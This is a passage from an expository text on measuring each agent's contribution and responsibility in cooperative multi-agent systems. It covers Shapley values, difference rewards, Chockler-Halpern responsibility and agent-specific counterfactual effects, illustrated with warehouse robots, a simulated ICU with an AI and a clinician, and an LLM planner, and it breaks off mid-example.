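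The remaining option is to compare the real action with the agent's average action. Wolpert and Tumer named this version the "aristocrat utility", and it was the one that did best with the measuring devices. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, adapted it to neural networks in a training method called COMA. They argue that a default action is hard to choose in many applications, and that trying out replacements in a simulator adds a separate simulation for each agent. COMA instead trains a *critic*, a network that sees the state and all the agents' actions and estimates $Q(s, a)$, the expected return after the joint action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's *advantage* is

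$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_i', a_{-i})).$$

The sum is the expected return when agent $i$ draws its action from its own policy and the other agents' actions stay the same. Given those actions, the critic outputs a value for each of agent $i$'s possible actions in a single pass, so the calculation needs no extra simulation.

COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed at the current step but lets them respond afterwards, because $Q$ already includes the team's later actions. In the warehouse, suppose B delivers the crate nine times in ten and otherwise waits. If the crate can only be delivered now, B's advantage for delivering it is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. If C can deliver it one step later and the discount factor is 0.99, waiting is worth 0.99 and B's advantage falls to 0.001.

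The advantage also can't measure an agent's overall contribution. Its average over the agent's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly zero, because the baseline is the average value of those actions with the same weights. Amato explains that subtracting the baseline doesn't bias learning, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took. But an observer can't add up an agent's advantages over many runs to find out how much it contributes. The advantage shows only whether a particular action was better or worse than the agent's usual choice. It also relies on the critic's estimates for actions the agent rarely takes, about which the critic has learned little.

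### Dividing the result among the team

The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, takes every combination of agents into account instead of just the full team. Let $v(S)$ be the result that a group $S$ can achieve without the others. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order, and record how much the result rises when agent $i$ joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that rise over all orders:

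$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $N$ is the whole team and $n$ is its size. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

In the warehouse, any group with B or C in it earns 1 and any other group earns 0. The three robots can join in six orders. In three of them, B joins before C and raises the result from 0 to 1. In the other three, C is already there and B adds nothing. So B and C each have a value of 1/2, and D has a value of 0.

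| Calculation | B | C | D | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the action, others fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 | Whose action produced this result |
| Remove the robot, others respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | What the team would lose without it |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | What it adds on average across all possible teams |

C gets half the credit for a crate it never touched because the Shapley value describes what the robots can do together, not what happened in one run. The value would help someone decide which robots to keep, but not investigate last night's delivery.

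The Shapley value is the only division of the full result that meets three conditions. Agents who add the same amount to every group get equal values, an agent who never adds anything gets zero, and if the result is the sum of two separate results, each agent's value is the sum of its values for those two results. Difference rewards, unlike Shapley values, don't always add up to the team's result. If a crate is so heavy that B and C must carry it together, removing either one reduces the result from 1 to 0, so their difference rewards add up to 2.

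The two robots' Shapley values for the heavy crate are 1/2 each, the same as for the light crate, which either robot could handle alone. Equal values therefore don't show whether the agents can replace each other or depend on each other, which matters if one of them fails. Removing one robot at a time does distinguish the cases, because the team's result drops by 0 for the light crate and by 1 for the heavy one.

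The other difficulty is the amount of computation. A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ possible groups, which is 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. When the environment or the policies involve chance, each group also has to play many times before its average result is reliable.

### Shapley values in learned teams

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) estimated Shapley values for teams of learned agents by sampling. For each agent, they repeatedly drew a random group, ran the game once with the agent and once without it, and averaged the differences in total reward. With $n$ agents and $M$ samples per agent, this takes $2Mn$ runs, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of exponentially. The average approaches the Shapley value only if each group is drawn as often as it would come before the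 agent in a random joining order, which differs from drawing every group equally often.

Heuillet and colleagues began with three predators chasing one prey. All three predators had the same speed but had learned to contribute unequally, and those that caught the prey more often had higher Shapley values. They then gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, against 1.3 for the prey, and the faster predators had higher Shapley values. With 1,000 samples per agent, the estimates were within 5% of the exact values on average when the speeds were equal. With unequal speeds, the average error was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest. The slowest predator's value was close to zero, so even a small error was a large percentage of it.

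Agreement between Shapley values and the number of catches is only a partial test, because a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate contributes without catching anything. Observers calculate Shapley values because counting catches can miss that kind of help. Heuillet and colleagues similarly point out that rewarding only the agent that contributed most during training would ignore strategies in which every agent was essential.

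Heuillet and colleagues' more persuasive test used Harvest, the apple-picking game, with six agents. Five had nearly equal Shapley values and the sixth had a value close to zero. In recorded games, the sixth wandered without picking apples and sometimes bumped into the edge of the map. When they removed it from the game, the total reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' values hardly changed. The removal alone could not show whether this agent was a reserve like C, which could also leave the full team without any loss. Its low Shapley value shows that it was not, because a reserve would have added something to the smaller groups.

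The experiments also show that the choice of stand-in affects the size of an agent's value. Missing agents either did nothing, acted at random, or copied the actions of a randomly chosen member of the group. All three methods ranked the agents consistently. But in Harvest, the values for doing nothing differed from those for one of the other stand-ins by an average of 73.1 units of reward, while the gap between the other two was 20.5. If five agents share 450 units about equally, each gets around 90, so changing the stand-in can move a value by most of an agent's share.

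Heuillet and colleagues recommend that the stand-in for a missing agent do nothing where the game allows it, because agents moving at random hit walls or strip trees bare, which spoils the result for everyone. Random stand-ins may also make the values smaller because they still pick some apples. The values add up to the difference between the full team's result and the result when every agent is missing, so anything the stand-ins earn reduces that total.

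Sampling remained slow. With five agents in Harvest, 1,000 samples per agent took about ten hours on a desktop processor. The method also gives only averages over many runs, and Heuillet and colleagues say it can't explain a single episode or a specific action.

### A cheaper score for each agent

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, went back to the difference reward. At every step of a test run, they copy the environment once for each agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing while the others take the actions they had already chosen. The agent's *importance* is the average loss of reward over $T$ steps:

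$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r^t - r_{-i}^t\big),$$

where $r^t$ is the team's reward and $r_{-i}^t$ is the reward in the copy where agent $i$ does nothing. A team of 20 needs 20 extra steps in place of about a million. In a timing test with 20 agents, calculating the Shapley values for a single step took roughly two hours.

The score was tested on two tasks with four agents. In one, agents with different strength levels gather food, and some items need several agents at once. In the other, robots carry shelves in a warehouse. In both, the agents see only the total reward, but the game also records each agent's own reward, which can serve as a check on the score. The score correlated strongly with both the Shapley values and the individual rewards, although the Shapley values ranked the agents correctly a little more often. In a simplified food game where the agents always had levels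 1, 2 and 3, the score ranked them correctly.

This agreement doesn't mean that importance can replace the Shapley value in general. Mahjoub and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't mathematically equivalent, since importance is calculated only for the full team. The Shapley values in their comparison also appear to be calculated step by step, from actions the agents had already chosen. In the crate example, such a calculation gives B all the credit and C none, because C never gets the chance to step in. The comparison therefore probably provides little evidence about redundancy, or about actions that help only later, like the predator's step aside. Importance misses those actions because it counts only the current step's reward.

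Mahjoub and colleagues used the score to investigate unexplained results from an earlier comparison of training methods. One was why an algorithm called MAA2C did better at gathering food than MAPPO, which is usually the stronger of the two. They found that the MAA2C agents contributed more equally. Similarly, when agents each had their own network instead of sharing one, a few agents contributed much more than the rest and the team earned less reward. Unequal contributions are a plausible explanation for the weaker results, because the game reassigns strength levels at random each time, so good agents should contribute about equally on average. But each comparison plots a single training run, and equal contributions may be a result of learning well rather than the reason for it.

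A low importance score is easy to misread. In a StarCraft-like battle, the best strategy requires some of the soldiers to die early. Once dead, they add nothing to the reward, so their importance is low for the rest of the battle, even though the team needed them to die. Mahjoub and colleagues also point out that an agent doing nothing is still visible and can still get in the way, and that some simulators have no do-nothing action. For those simulators, they suggest random actions or a network that learns which action would have the least impact.

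### Objections to Shapley values

Most criticism of Shapley values concerns their use in explaining a single prediction, where many methods treat the model's inputs, or *features*, as players and divide the prediction among them. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that these methods generally don't explain what they are meant to. Only some of their objections apply to agents.

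One problem with Shapley values is that duplicating a feature in a dataset changes the values of the other features, although the model makes the same predictions. The same can happen with robots. Suppose A must open a gate before B can carry a crate through, so each has a value of 1/2. If C joins and can carry just as well as B, A's value rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. This seems right for a team, because C is a real addition and A is now the only robot that nobody can replace. But the values also depend on what the observer counts as one agent. If separate programs control B's wheels and arm, and the observer counts them as two players, A's value in the original pair drops from 1/2 to 1/3, though the team hasn't changed.

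As a remedy, Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019 to average only over orders that put causes before their effects. In the first crate example, C acts only when B fails to, so one could count only the orders in which B joins before C. B's value is then 1 and C's is 0, the same as their difference rewards. But the values then depend on which orders the observer thinks are legitimate, and Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

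A second objection is that the calculation puts the model in situations that didn't occur in training. If a dataset always contains two numbers and their product, changing the product alone creates an impossible input, and the model's response to it affects the explanation. Learned agents have the same problem. An agent that trained with five active teammates may behave strangely among five motionless ones, and its results in that setting count towards its Shapley value. The simulator partly answers this objection for agents, because a team can lose members and the simulator shows what the remaining agents would then achieve. That helps predict the effect of breakdowns, but it is less useful for describing how the complete team works, and it doesn't show how well a smaller team would do if it trained from the start without the missing agents.

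*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction has a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one has a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because every group of players is acceptable in the original theory, whereas some sets of features should not count when explaining a prediction. This objection is weaker for agents, since most groups of agents can at least attempt the task.

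Even so, an agent with a Shapley value of 0 can be important. Suppose that A alone would deliver two crates and B alone would deliver one, but together they block each other in a narrow corridor and deliver only one. B adds 1 if it joins first and takes away 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet removing B would double the team's deliveries. An observer can catch such cases by checking each agent's contributions before averaging them, especially what it adds when it joins last.

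### Responsibility for a particular result

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that handles redundancy but stays with what happened in one run. Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single voter made the difference, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them had anything to do with the victory. Chockler and Halpern count how many other things would have to change before the result depended on one person's vote. If the smallest such number is $k$, that voter's *degree of responsibility* is

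$$\frac{1}{k + 1}.$$

After an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one more switch could change the winner, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, any of the six winning voters could have changed the outcome alone, so each has a degree of 1, and the five losing voters have 0. Difference rewards would be 0 for everyone after the 11–0 vote and 1 for each of the six winning voters after the 6–5 vote. Each voter's Shapley value under majority rule is 1/11 in both cases, because it depends on the rules and not on how people voted. Degrees of responsibility aren't shares of the result, since they add up to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote and 6 after the 6–5 vote.

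Another of their examples has the same structure as the crate. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. In the warehouse, B corresponds to Suzy and C to Billy. If one may imagine that B doesn't deliver and C still doesn't step in, the result depends on B with no other change, and B's degree is 1. But C reliably steps in when B doesn't deliver, so one could rule that combination out as unreasonable. The observer then has to suppose that C was also unavailable, which is one extra change, and B's degree falls to 1/2. C and D have a degree of 0 either way. Choosing which imagined situations to allow is therefore another form of the choice between holding teammates fixed and letting them respond.

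The answer also depends on which variables the observer includes and how those variables affect each other. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) accepts that something can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one, and that there may be no single right model. Halpern considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the situation better instead of about what "cause" means.

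Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system would survive failures. A component with a degree of 1 is critical, and a degree of 1/3 means that the system can withstand any two simultaneous failures. Removing agents from a team one at a time can't provide this information. Computing the degree requires searching through combinations of changes, however, and no known method does this efficiently for large models in general.

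They also separate responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what the agent knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because that is the degree of responsibility he could expect to have before firing. This distinction matters for agents that see only part of the state, since one of them may cause a failure it could not have foreseen.

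Both numbers leave out an agent's intentions and the other actions it could have taken, so neither is a moral judgement. For example, D's degree of responsibility for the delivery is 0 whether it was able to carry crates or had a flat battery.

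## Through which teammates did the effect of an action travel?

Suppose the AI in the sepsis example recommends treatment C, the clinician, who can override its recommendations, is also involved in the patient's care, and the patient does badly. Recommending treatment E instead might have a large *total counterfactual effect*, which is the change in a run's outcome if one action had been different and everything after it had responded. E might look good only because the clinician would have overridden it. To check this, the observer has to measure how much of the effect passed through the clinician.

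### Three versions of one run

Triantafyllou and colleagues call this quantity the *agent-specific effect*. It depends on three versions of the same run:

- In the *real run*, the AI recommended C, and everything went as recorded.
- In the *changed run*, the AI recommends E, and the clinician, the AI and the patient's condition all respond to the change.
- In the *mixed run*, the AI recommends C and later repeats its real recommendations, but the clinician does what he would have done in the changed run.

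The effect through the clinician is the outcome of the mixed run minus the outcome of the real run. The AI's recommendations are the same in both, so any difference in the outcome comes from the clinician's actions. In a larger team, the observer chooses a group of agents $N$. Those agents copy their later actions from the changed run and everyone else repeats their real ones:

$$\text{ASE}^{N} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{\text{mixed}(N)} \mid \tau\,\big] - Y_{\text{real}},$$

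where $\tau$ is the recorded run and $Y$ is the outcome, for example 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not.

The estimate uses the three steps of a counterfactual, with one extra simulation:

1. Draw a set of values for the noise terms that is consistent with everything in the recorded run.
2. With that noise, simulate the changed run and write down what the chosen agents do.
3. With the same noise, simulate the mixed run. Keep the original action, copy the chosen agents' later actions from step 2 and everyone else's from the recording, and note the outcome.
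4. Repeat with new draws, average the outcomes and subtract the real one.

The experiments used 100 draws for each effect. Step 1 requires an assumption about how noise enters the equations, called noise monotonicity, because the data don't determine the answer without one.

### A clinician who looks only at the patient

The usual way to trace an effect is to measure a *path-specific effect*. The observer draws the causal diagram, cuts some of the arrows and measures how much of the effect remains. To isolate the effect through the clinician, the observer would cut the arrow from the AI's recommendation to the patient and hold the AI's later recommendations at their real values. The clinician then sees E, but the patient gets C unless the clinician overrides E.

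This works for a single decision but can fail over several. Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. Suppose also that E would have made the patient critical, and that the clinician would then have given a treatment that worked. With the arrow cut, E can't make the patient critical, so the clinician never takes over. The path-specific effect is therefore zero for any such clinician, even though his response would have saved the patient. In the mixed run, the clinician does take over, because his actions come from the changed run.

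Putting the arrow back causes the opposite error. If the clinician never overrides anything, E now reaches the patient directly, and the calculation can show a positive effect "through the clinician" even though the clinician did nothing.

The mixed run also has a weakness, because it can combine actions and situations that would never occur together. In the example, the clinician gives a patient who isn't critical a treatment chosen for one who is. If the treatment helps only critical patients, the agent-specific effect will be zero or negative, even though the takeover would have saved the patient in the changed run. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a teammate's response was unimportant, since the response may have been useful only in the changed run.

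Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the two measures in a simulated intensive care unit. The simulator tracks four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes. Each of the eight treatments is a combination of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The clinician, also a program, learned from the simulator's true probabilities. The AI learned from a version that overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors, so the clinician has a reason to override it. A trust setting determines how often the clinician does so.

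They generated 100 failed runs for each trust setting and found 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of a better outcome by at least 80 percentage points. A better outcome means only that the patient would not have died at the step when he did, not that he would have recovered. At a fairly high trust setting of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions also had an effect through the clinician of more than 0.75. An investigator who looked only at total effects would have concluded in all these cases that the AI should have recommended something else. Yet the change in the clinician's behaviour would have been enough to prevent most of these deaths, even if the AI had kept its original recommendation.

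As the clinician's trust in the AI rose, the average effect through the clinician fell, and it reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect could still be positive then. The zero follows from the definition, because a clinician who never overrides the AI does the same thing in all three versions of the run. So the result shows that the measure gives a sensible value in a case where the answer is known, but we learn little from it about real clinicians. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could reveal how far a clinician trusts an AI, though an observer would need a good model of how both of them behave.

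### Splitting the whole effect

The effect through the clinician is only part of the total effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) accounts for all of it. Its main example is another failed run in the same simulator, in which the AI recommended antibiotics with ventilation at step 10 and the clinician accepted. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given antibiotics with vasopressors, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

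The mixed run now includes all the agents. The patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but from then on both the clinician and the AI act as they would have if the patient had received vasopressors instead.

| Version | Treatment at step 10 | Later actions of clinician and AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real run | Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Mixed run | Ventilation | As they would be after vasopressors | 37.4% |
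| Changed run | Vasopressors | As they would be after vasopressors | 82% |

The *total agent-specific effect* is the step from the real run to the mixed run, 0.374. It measures what the agents' later responses would have achieved without the vasopressors. The *reverse state-specific effect* goes from the changed run back to the mixed run. It measures what would be lost if the vasopressors had not affected the patient at step 10 but everyone went on acting as if they had. Here it is $0.374 - 0.82 = -0.446$. The total effect is the difference between the two:

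$$\text{total effect} = \text{total agent-specific effect} - \text{reverse state-specific effect}$$

$$0.82 = 0.374 - (-0.446).$$

The agents' later actions carried 45.6% of the effect, and the patient's condition carried the other 54.4%. The "state" part covers only the new treatment's direct effect on the patient's next state. If a later action by the clinician improves the patient's condition, that improvement counts toward the agents' part.

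The state part is measured in reverse because the forward effect, found by giving the vasopressors and making everyone repeat their real later actions, doesn't generally add up with the agents' part to the total effect. Suppose the patient recovers only with one dose now and another later, and the AI would recommend the later dose only after the first. Neither dose works alone, so the forward state effect and the agents' part are both 0, but the total effect is 1. The reverse effect is −1, because taking away the first dose when the second is in place turns success into failure. Subtracting the reverse effect from the agents' part gives the correct total, 0 − (−1) = 1.

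The parts add up to the total because this calculation assigns the whole benefit to the patient's state, although the agents' response was just as necessary. Starting with the forward state effect and counting the remainder as the agents' part would be equally correct, and would assign the whole benefit to the agents. The 54.4% in the sepsis run therefore includes what the vasopressors would have achieved on their own, plus anything they would have achieved only in combination with later decisions. Subtracting both the forward state effect and the agents' part from the first calculation from the total gives the size of the joint part.

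The order makes no difference when contributions add up. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) study teams whose members act in a fixed order and share a reward, such as a chain of language models. They assume that the expected reward is a sum with one term per agent, so an agent's credit separates into a direct effect, from its own term, and an indirect effect, from changes in what later agents do. They call this separation "an artifact of additivity", and it fails in the example of the two doses.

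### Dividing the agents' part

The 0.374 still combines the later responses of two agents, the AI and the clinician. The clinician is included because changing their action at step 10 would also have changed their later actions. An agent-specific effect could be calculated for each, but the two effects don't have to add up to 0.374, because an improvement might require both the AI to recommend something different and the clinician to stop overriding it.

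Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value here. The players are the agents, and a group is worth its agent-specific effect. With two agents, the clinician's share is

$$\phi_{\text{clinician}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ASE}^{\{\text{clinician}\}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{ASE}^{\{\text{both}\}} - \text{ASE}^{\{\text{AI}\}}\right),$$

which averages what the clinician adds alone with what the clinician adds once the AI is already responding. In the vasopressor example, the AI gets the larger share. From the percentages in the paper, the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect, or about 0.22, and the clinician's for 19.1%, or about 0.16.

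For a wider test, they generated 600 failed runs and kept the 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, so adding them could be badly misleading. The Shapley shares always added up, but they do so by definition, so this isn't evidence that the division is right. The shares also changed with trust as expected. The clinician's share fell to zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation, and the AI's rose to cover all of the agents' part.

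These averages cover only actions whose alternatives would almost certainly have changed the outcome. The effect could be split quite differently between clinician and AI for ordinary decisions, where another treatment might have helped a little.

### The planner that got no credit

In the other experiment in the 2025 paper, two programs called actors move around a grid, fetching objects from boxes and delivering them. A third agent, the planner, is a language model that tells the actors what to pick up and where to take it. Some coloured cells impose a random penalty, which is much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour.

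In the real run, the planner told both actors to take pink objects to the pink delivery point, and the team's total reward was 183.2. Triantafyllou and colleagues then forced the second actor to pick up a green object instead. In response, the planner sent the second actor to the green delivery point. The first actor acted exactly as before. In the counterfactual run printed in the paper, the team earned 199.0, a gain of 15.8.

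The printed run is detailed enough to work out the two parts of this gain, leaving aside the discounting that the paper applies. For the mixed run, Triantafyllou and colleagues have the second actor take its new route through the green cells but charge it the penalties for carrying pink. With the green object, it paid 55 points in four green cells. With the pink object and the same random draws, it would have paid 190. The team's reward in the mixed run is therefore $199 - 135 = 64$, and the parts are

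$$\underbrace{64 - 183.2}_{\text{through the agents: } -119.2} \;+\; \underbrace{199 - 64}_{\text{through the state: } +135} \;=\; 15.8.$$

The agents' response would have caused a loss on its own and was worthwhile only because the actor was carrying green. Percentages like those in the sepsis example would be useless here, because the agents would account for about −750% of the gain and the state for about 850%.

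The Shapley division assigned all of the agents' part of the effect to the second actor. The first actor got zero because it didn't react to the change. The planner also got zero, even though it reacted by issuing a new instruction.

The planner gets zero because of how the mixed run works. An instruction can't move an object or incur a penalty, so it affects the reward only if an actor follows it. When the planner is in the chosen group and the second actor isn't, the planner issues its new instruction, but the actor repeats its real movements, so the instruction has no effect. When the second actor is in the group, it copies its movements from the changed run, where the planner had already redirected it, so adding the planner makes no difference. The actor therefore gets the credit for following the planner's instruction.

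In another experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the planner's instruction instead, so that the planner told the second actor to pick up green. The total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through the second actor's behaviour. The state part was zero because the planner can't affect the environment directly.

The agent-specific effect therefore shows whose actions carried the effect into the environment, not necessarily who made the decision. Ranking the agents by importance using these scores would put the planner last, though it directed both of the others. To measure the planner's part in the response, one could force the second actor to pick up green, hold the planner to its original instructions and let the actor respond to those. The loss compared with the changed run would measure the value of the new instruction. The AI in the sepsis simulator has less of this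 problem, because its recommendation becomes the treatment unless the clinician steps in.

### Which moments mattered

The 2025 method also divides the state part, giving a score to each state after the changed action. It does this by looking at uncertainty. Each draw of the noise produces a mixed run and a changed run, and the gap between their outcomes varies from draw to draw. The average gap is the reverse state-specific effect. The method then goes through the run in order and asks how much less the gap would vary if one also knew the random events at step $k$:

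$$\psi_k = \frac{\text{variance removed by knowing the noise at step } k}{\text{total variance of the gap}} \times \text{reverse state-specific effect}.$$

In the vasopressor example, nearly all the score went to the patient's state at step 13. If the observer knew what that state would have been, almost no uncertainty would remain about this part of the effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues also applied the method to 437 other alternative actions in the simulator, chosen because their state part was neither tiny nor nearly certain. In most runs, a few states received most of the score. Someone checking the analysis can use the scores to find the few predictions that have to be right.

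But the scores reflect how unpredictable each state was, so a high score doesn't mean that the treatment had its main effect at that moment. In the grid, only the four states in which the second actor crossed a green cell had nonzero scores, and the scores fell from one cell to the next. Yet each cell added the same amount to the effect on average, because all four have the same average penalty, 40 points normally and 10 with a green object. They differ only in how much the penalty varies. In a world without randomness, the gap wouldn't vary at all, and the method couldn't divide it.

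### From effect to blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose using the decomposition to refine judgements of blame. Existing methods first look for actions that, if changed, would probably have prevented the failure, and then ask how far the agent could have foreseen this. In the vasopressor example, one might expect the clinician to predict how the drugs would affect the patient and what they themselves would do next. But the clinician might be unable to predict how the AI would respond, especially if it was a new version. Leaving out the 26.5% of the effect that travelled through the AI gives the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

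The missing 26.5% represents helpful things the AI would have done later in a run that never took place, so it doesn't measure the AI's blame. At step 10, the AI actually recommended ventilation. Judging that recommendation requires a separate calculation that changes the recommendation instead of the clinician's decision.

The 73.5% may also be too high by the paper's reasoning. The state part includes any benefit that the vasopressors would have had only when combined with later actions, as with the two doses. If some of those actions were the AI's, the clinician couldn't have foreseen that benefit either, but it still counts towards the clinician's share.

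The 82% also relies on hindsight, because it uses the whole recorded run, including how the patient responded after step 10, which the clinician didn't know when acting. With what was known at the time, ventilation might have looked nearly as good. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame, as in the example of the marksmen, uses what the agent could expect before acting. To assess blame this way, an investigator would need a second estimate based only on what the clinician knew at step 10.

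Even a correct estimate of an agent's effect may not settle whether the agent was responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the real example of one author's uncle, who braked at a yellow light and broke his neck when a lorry too heavy to stop in time hit his car from behind. The paper uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition, in which responsibility depends on whether the agent could have acted otherwise and prevented the result. By that definition, the lorry driver wasn't responsible. The uncle might have been, if driving on would have avoided the collision, though few people would blame him for stopping at a traffic light. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility may depend on what each agent was capable of, as well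 as on what it did.

The definition of a cause also affects how much responsibility each agent is assigned. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested Halpern and Pearl's standard definition on agents playing the card game Goofspiel. The definition often picked out causes that broke two conditions the paper argues any cause should meet. Correcting for this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of between 50% and 112%, depending on how they were calculated.

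The same paper fixes a loophole in Chockler and Halpern's formula for degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other changes needed before the result depends on the agent. Over a long run, those changes could include the agent's own actions, so an agent could lower its responsibility by making more mistakes. One fatal mistake would give it a degree of 1, but three mistakes that all had to be undone to save the result would give it only 1/3. The paper extends the formula to prevent this.

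For now, the decomposition is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for assigning percentages of blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) call for more empirical studies and say that anyone using agent-specific effects in areas such as healthcare should first make sure the results fit human intuitions and norms.

### Larger teams and longer runs

The exact Shapley division requires an agent-specific effect for every group of agents, so the number of calculations doubles with each extra agent. Ten agents and 100 draws of the noise require about 100,000 mixed runs for one alternative action. Triantafyllou and colleagues point to a sampling method that needs on the order of $n(\log n)^2$ evaluations for $n$ agents and still divides the whole effect.

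The agents' computing time may matter more than the number of groups. In the grid, the language model took up more than 90% of the time needed to simulate one counterfactual run. A mixed run doesn't require consulting the agents again, because every later action is copied from either the recording or the changed run. If an observer saves the changed run for each draw and reuses it for every group, the language model has to act in only 100 runs, and the 100,000 mixed runs need only the simulator. Someone who has no simulator and must test each combination in the real environment can't save time this way.

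The computation for the state part grows in proportion to $h$, the number of steps in the run. Treating several consecutive steps as one reduces the computation but makes the answer less precise. If a single state accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, as in the vasopressor example, a search that repeatedly halves the run can find that state in about $\log h$ rounds instead of $h$.

Deshmukh and colleagues avoid most of this work by giving up some detail. They fit their sum of separate contributions to a batch of recorded runs with a single regression. To estimate an agent's indirect effect, they generate new actions from the later agents' policies and score them with the fitted sum, which requires no further runs in the environment. In a test with 16 agents and known correct answers, the average squared error of the credits was one-thirtieth of the error from giving every agent the shared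 reward. If two agents' actions matter only in combination, the sum needs extra terms for pairs of agents. Because the method averages over what later agents might do and doesn't infer the noise in a recorded run, it can estimate how good a recommendation like E is in general, including the clinician's likely responses, but not whether E would have saved this patient.

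## What must be assumed before the estimates count as causal?

In the failed sepsis run, the estimate that vasopressors would have worked 82% of the time depends on an assumption about chance that no record or experiment could confirm. Other measures of influence don't need that assumption, but they do need assumptions about who moved first, what a teammate remembered, and how it would respond to something new. An observer can check some of these.

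### Two coins

Suppose B flips a fair coin at every step to decide between left and right, while A either moves or waits. Here are two models of B:

- In the first, heads means left whatever A does.
- In the second, heads means left if A waits and right if A moves.

In both models, B goes left half the time whether A moves or waits. A million recorded runs would look the same under either model, and so would the results of an experiment that made A move or wait at random.

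Suppose that in one run A moved and B went left. In the first model, the coin landed heads, so B would have gone left even if A had waited. In the second, it landed tails, so B would have gone right if A had waited. A's action therefore changed what B did only in the second model.

A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in every model that fits the available data and the stated assumptions. The effect of A's action on B in this run isn't identifiable, but the influence score of Jaques and colleagues is. The score compares B's probabilities, which are 50% in every case, so it is zero in both models.

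Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that an agent-specific effect is unidentifiable, even when averaged over many runs, if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. This is because the mixed run combines two versions of events with the same noise, and no experiment can put one patient through both.

With simulated agents, one could save the random numbers and replay the run with agent A's action changed. This gives a definite answer about A's effect on that run, but the answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into actions. Two sampling routines can give every action the same probability and still produce different actions in the replay. The random numbers also have to stay attached to the same events. If the changed action causes one extra draw, every later event gets a different random number, and the replay will contain differences that have nothing to do with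 A.

### Putting the outcomes in order

The sepsis figures depend on an assumption called *noise monotonicity*, which excludes the second coin. It requires that the possible values of each variable have an order, such as "left, then right", and that increasing the variable's noise term never moves the variable down that order, whatever the situation.

Let B's coin be a number $U$ between 0 and 1. In the first model, B goes left if $U$ is below 0.5. In the second, B follows the same rule when A waits, but when A moves, B goes left if $U$ is above 0.5. In the second model, raising $U$ from 0.2 to 0.8 changes B's action from left to right when A waits and from right to left when A moves, so neither order of the two actions works.

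Triantafyllou and colleagues show how to build a model that satisfies the assumption. The variable $X$ takes the first value in the order at which the cumulative probability reaches $U$:

$$X = \min\{v : P(X \le v \mid \text{causes}) \ge U\}.$$

Any team's behaviour can be written in this form, so the assumption restricts only what would have happened otherwise, and no observed behaviour could show that it is wrong. For Ben, it gives a one-in-three chance that Ana's action made the difference. It rules out the version of Ben who uses two separate random numbers, for whom the chance was 40%.

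With two possible values, the order doesn't matter. With more, it can decide the answer, as Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show with an event that has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the real action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability after the alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

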